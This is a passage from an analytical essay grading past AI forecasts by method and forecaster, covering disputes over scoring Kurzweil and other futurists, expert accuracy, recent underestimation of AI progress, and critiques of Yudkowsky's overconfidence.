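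- Building a new theory from evolution and first principles. Yudkowsky argued from the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains that an AI with the right design could shoot ahead of the world.
- Asking who has money and what they want. Hibbard did this when he predicted that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AI.
- Drawing a historical analogy, as Shulman did with nuclear weapons.
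- Distrusting politics in general. The policy chapter of Yudkowsky's 2001 design document assumed that the public would panic and that legislators would misunderstand.

| Way of reasoning | Borne out | Partly borne out | Wrong | Untested or too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tested economics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New theory | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Money and motives | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
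| Historical analogy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Distrust of politics | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Most forecasters mixed these methods, so a few forecasts could go in a different row. The row for money and motives includes what Chalmers, Tomasik and Goertzel expected rival states to do, and Moravec's belief that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate a person.

Forecasts that reasoned from trends or from economics have all been right so far, but only three of them have been settled. Luck could easily produce that record. If six methods each made two forecasts, and every forecast had an even chance of being right, there would be an 82% chance that at least one method got both right.

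The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. Moravec correctly predicted the price of computing by extending a trend, but he guessed wrong about what people would pay for. Hibbard foresaw who would pay for AI, but he set his limit for regulated machines without allowing for the growth of computing power, and supercomputers passed it within five years.

Yudkowsky's distrust of politics led him to accurate forecasts when he could name a specific obstacle, but to wrong ones when he relied on a low opinion of the people involved. His four failures about politics all concern the kind of people who would oppose or regulate AI. He expected opponents to panic, to be badly informed and to have no plan if a ban failed, and he expected legislators to copy Asimov. His two successes relied on the observations that a court can't tell whether programmers have fooled themselves about an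 AI's goals, and that humanity has no way to decide jointly to give up a technology.

### Do ideas with a record do better?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson thought people can't distinguish theories that explain the past from theories merely fitted to it, so he wanted to rely on ideas that had already made successful predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes, from a small sample, that this was a good policy.

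Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware in AI because of his account of human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Hanson relied on how other industries had developed and had no special theory of intelligence.

Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, is the main exception. Hanson thought it promising. Yudkowsky rejected it from first principles and was right, probably because Cyc already existed and anyone could examine it, whereas his theory of takeoff was about a machine nobody had built.

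Hanson's rule also leaves open which past pattern to use. In his second model, farming and industry each sped up the world economy, and another such jump is due. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested models of this kind by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A different climate could have changed when farming began, and industry might have come later if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates were accidents, they are poor evidence for when the next jump will come. The test favours Moore's law, the trend Moravec used, over Hanson's model, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped Moore's law in a surviving technological civilisation. However, the test was new and depends on the imagination of whoever applies it.

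A broader study also favours trends. In a 2016 review of what people knew about when AI would arrive, Luke Muehlhauser, by then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, cited a 2012 study by Mullins of past technology forecasts. It suggests that extending numerical trends usually beats expert judgement and every other method. Even so, Muehlhauser gave very little weight to calculations like Moravec's, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does and better algorithms can make up for weak hardware. Trends in chip prices are therefore much weaker evidence about when a machine will think than about future chip prices.

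### Are experts any better?

A well-known study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), seemed to show that expertise didn't help at all. It used 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates contradicted each other, and the paper reported that they looked no different from non-experts' dates or from earlier predictions that had failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. The data did not support the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

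Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a predicted date, including whether they relied on expert authority. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

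Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The table can't show which group was right, because many of the dates haven't passed. It also doesn't show that working on AGI makes people optimistic, since optimists are more likely to choose that work.

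Reputation was a poor guide in at least one famous case. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, expected progress far too soon, though Armstrong and colleagues think their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers resented, understood the field's difficulties much better.

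### How accurate are futurists?

The answer depends heavily on who scores the forecasts, and Kurzweil is the best example. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Armstrong recruited volunteers to check the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that they rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The programmer Dan Luu checked a different list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022 and found that 7% were right.

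Luu also criticised the volunteers' work. For 2009, eight people supplied 506 ratings of 172 predictions, about three per prediction, and they could skip any prediction. For 2019, 12% of individual ratings were "true", but when Luu looked at the average rating for each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out as "true". He treats 3% as the fairer figure, but neither method gives a reliable percentage. Averaging makes extreme results rarer at both ends, and only 32 predictions (30%) averaged out as "false", compared with Karnofsky's figure of 52%, which apparently comes from counting single ratings.

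Kurzweil and Moravec both extended trends, so the method alone doesn't explain Kurzweil's poor score. Moravec mostly used one series of measurements, while Kurzweil applied exponential growth to almost everything. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade the annual rise would be more than a year. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

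Luu and Karnofsky disagree about futurists in general. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those who had made enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. They tended to explain everything with one or two big ideas, know little about the details and ignore their past mistakes. For comparison, he chose people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against wild claims. All of them except perhaps Caplan knew their subjects in depth. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

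Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them didn't favor people whose forecasts had come true. The scorers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and kept predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Of the predictions that were neither ambiguous nor near misses, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, a record that Karnofsky called "fine".

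Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but that explains little of the gap, because the three writers would still score 35%, 40% and 28% if every near miss and ambiguous case counted as a failure. Disagreement about what counts as a prediction probably explains more. Luu objects that the scorers gave credit for vague statements, such as one that something "may well" happen. Both men were also arguing for a position. Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, which is easier to believe if long-range forecasts are often right, and Luu was partly attacking that kind of argument.

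They do agree that futurists have usually been too sure of themselves. A forecaster who is right half the time about difficult questions can be very useful to a government, but only if the forecaster doesn't claim 95% accuracy.

### When forecasters expected too little

The Singularity Institute expected superhuman AI far too early, but most forecasters in recent years have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

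AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

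His explanation is useful for anyone who forecasts by extending trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems to have barely improved may be about to improve a lot.

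Some forecasters did expect too much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. With data up to July, that rose to about 75%, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped to write the scenario they were grading, but Todd also puts the pace below what they predicted. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

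Todd's results fit Luu's view that knowledge of the subject matters, since AI experts beat general forecasters. But the results cover a short period in which one field moved unusually fast. Someone who simply expected more progress than the experts did would have forecast well in 2025 and terribly in 1956.

### Is Yudkowsky's record one of overconfidence?

Garfinkel (2022) argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. By then Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were accepting this on Yudkowsky's authority. He gives six examples, which he acknowledges are "cherry-picked".

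He considers two of them clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet. In 2001 he expected his small team to build a superhuman AI by about 2010.

The other examples depend more on Garfinkel's judgement. One is Yudkowsky's confidence, in his debate with Hanson, that a small team could set off a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky argued partly that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very complicated. Garfinkel accepts that a fairly short program might match a human mind. But a short program can still need enormous computing power, as AI developers found.

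Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky's early arguments about AI risk had large gaps. They relied on a sudden takeoff, which many researchers later came to doubt, yet Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% at the time. Nobody can yet judge how accurate that estimate was, but Garfinkel thinks the arguments then available didn't justify it.

One critic replied in the comments that for someone who opens up a new subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make bold claims have no embarrassing failures. A list of the dates Yudkowsky got wrong leaves out that he was among the first to argue in detail that advanced AI could be dangerous, and that many leading scientists later agreed the danger was serious.

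Yudkowsky's early attention to the danger is a good reason to read him, but Garfinkel answers that whether to trust his probabilities is a separate question. That early attention also doesn't set him apart from Vinge, Joy, Bostrom or Hibbard, who were worried too and disagreed with him about much else.

The critic accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and suggested adjusting for that while still taking his general view of the problem seriously. Another commenter objected that some decisions depend heavily on how likely AI is to kill everyone. For a donor who wants to prevent pandemics that could end humanity, that work matters in half of possible futures if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in only one in 10,000 if the chance is 99.99%.

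Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the nanotechnology forecast and 21 when he wrote the 2001 document, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel concedes that using such old work may be unfair, but he uses it because the nanotechnology forecast so closely resembles Yudkowsky's later one. Both predict near-certain catastrophe soon from a new technology.

Discounting the early work would greatly change Yudkowsky's record, because 13 of the 16 graded forecasts under his own name date from 2001. Of the other three, all from 2008, one succeeded, one failed and one remains untested. Three forecasts are far too few to show that he was overconfident. His youth is less of an excuse for his reasoning, since most members of SL4 shared his distrust of regulation.

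### What else could explain the grades?

Some methods may look better because people used them on easier questions. Predicting whether computers will keep getting cheaper is easier than predicting how fast an AI will improve itself. Luu makes a similar point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts on politics and economics did little better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. Continuing trends may be easier to predict than revolutions. In Karnofsky's study, scorers rated each prediction for difficulty, and Heinlein's success rate was 32% overall but 6% on the difficult ones. Nobody has rated the early AI forecasts this way, but Moravec's hardware forecast would surely rate as easier than Yudkowsky's forecast of takeoff.

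The forecasters also influenced each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one large collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He also suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations had shaped many of the later expert opinions, so forecasters who agree may all be repeating one calculation.

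A forecaster's stated reasons may not be the real ones. When Muehlhauser persuaded people that part of their argument about when AI would arrive was wrong, they rarely changed their dates. Grace noticed that Kurzweil gave much the same forecast whether or not he mentioned hardware trends. If people often choose a conclusion first, comparing their arguments is less useful for learning which ones work.

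Another problem is that readers pass on texts that turned out to be interesting. Hibbard probably benefits most from this. People remember his proposal to regulate AI by computing power because governments later did something similar, and other critics on the same mailing lists may have made worse guesses that nobody quotes. The opposite may be true of Yudkowsky, whose fame gives critics a reason to search through what he wrote at 20.

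The largest distortion comes from one surprise, the enormous amount of computing that training requires. It largely decided the outcome of Hibbard's forecasts about wealthy organisations and large computing facilities, Hanson's about hardware, Moravec's about supercomputers, and the Singularity Institute's plan to build its own superintelligence. Five independent results that each favoured one side by 2.7 to 1 would together favour it by about 143 to 1, but if one fact decided all five, the true figure could be as low as 2.7 to 1. Several of these forecasts could also look quite different if researchers find a way to build much better AI on a few chips.

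Yudkowsky's mistakes about campaigners and lawmakers don't depend on the cost of training. Even if training had been cheap, informed opponents of AI would probably have appeared, and legislators could still have chosen reporting rules over Asimov's laws. This objection therefore weakens the evidence against general distrust of politics less than it weakens the evidence for reasoning from trends, from economics or by following the money. But nearly all the evidence against general distrust comes from one chapter by one young author.
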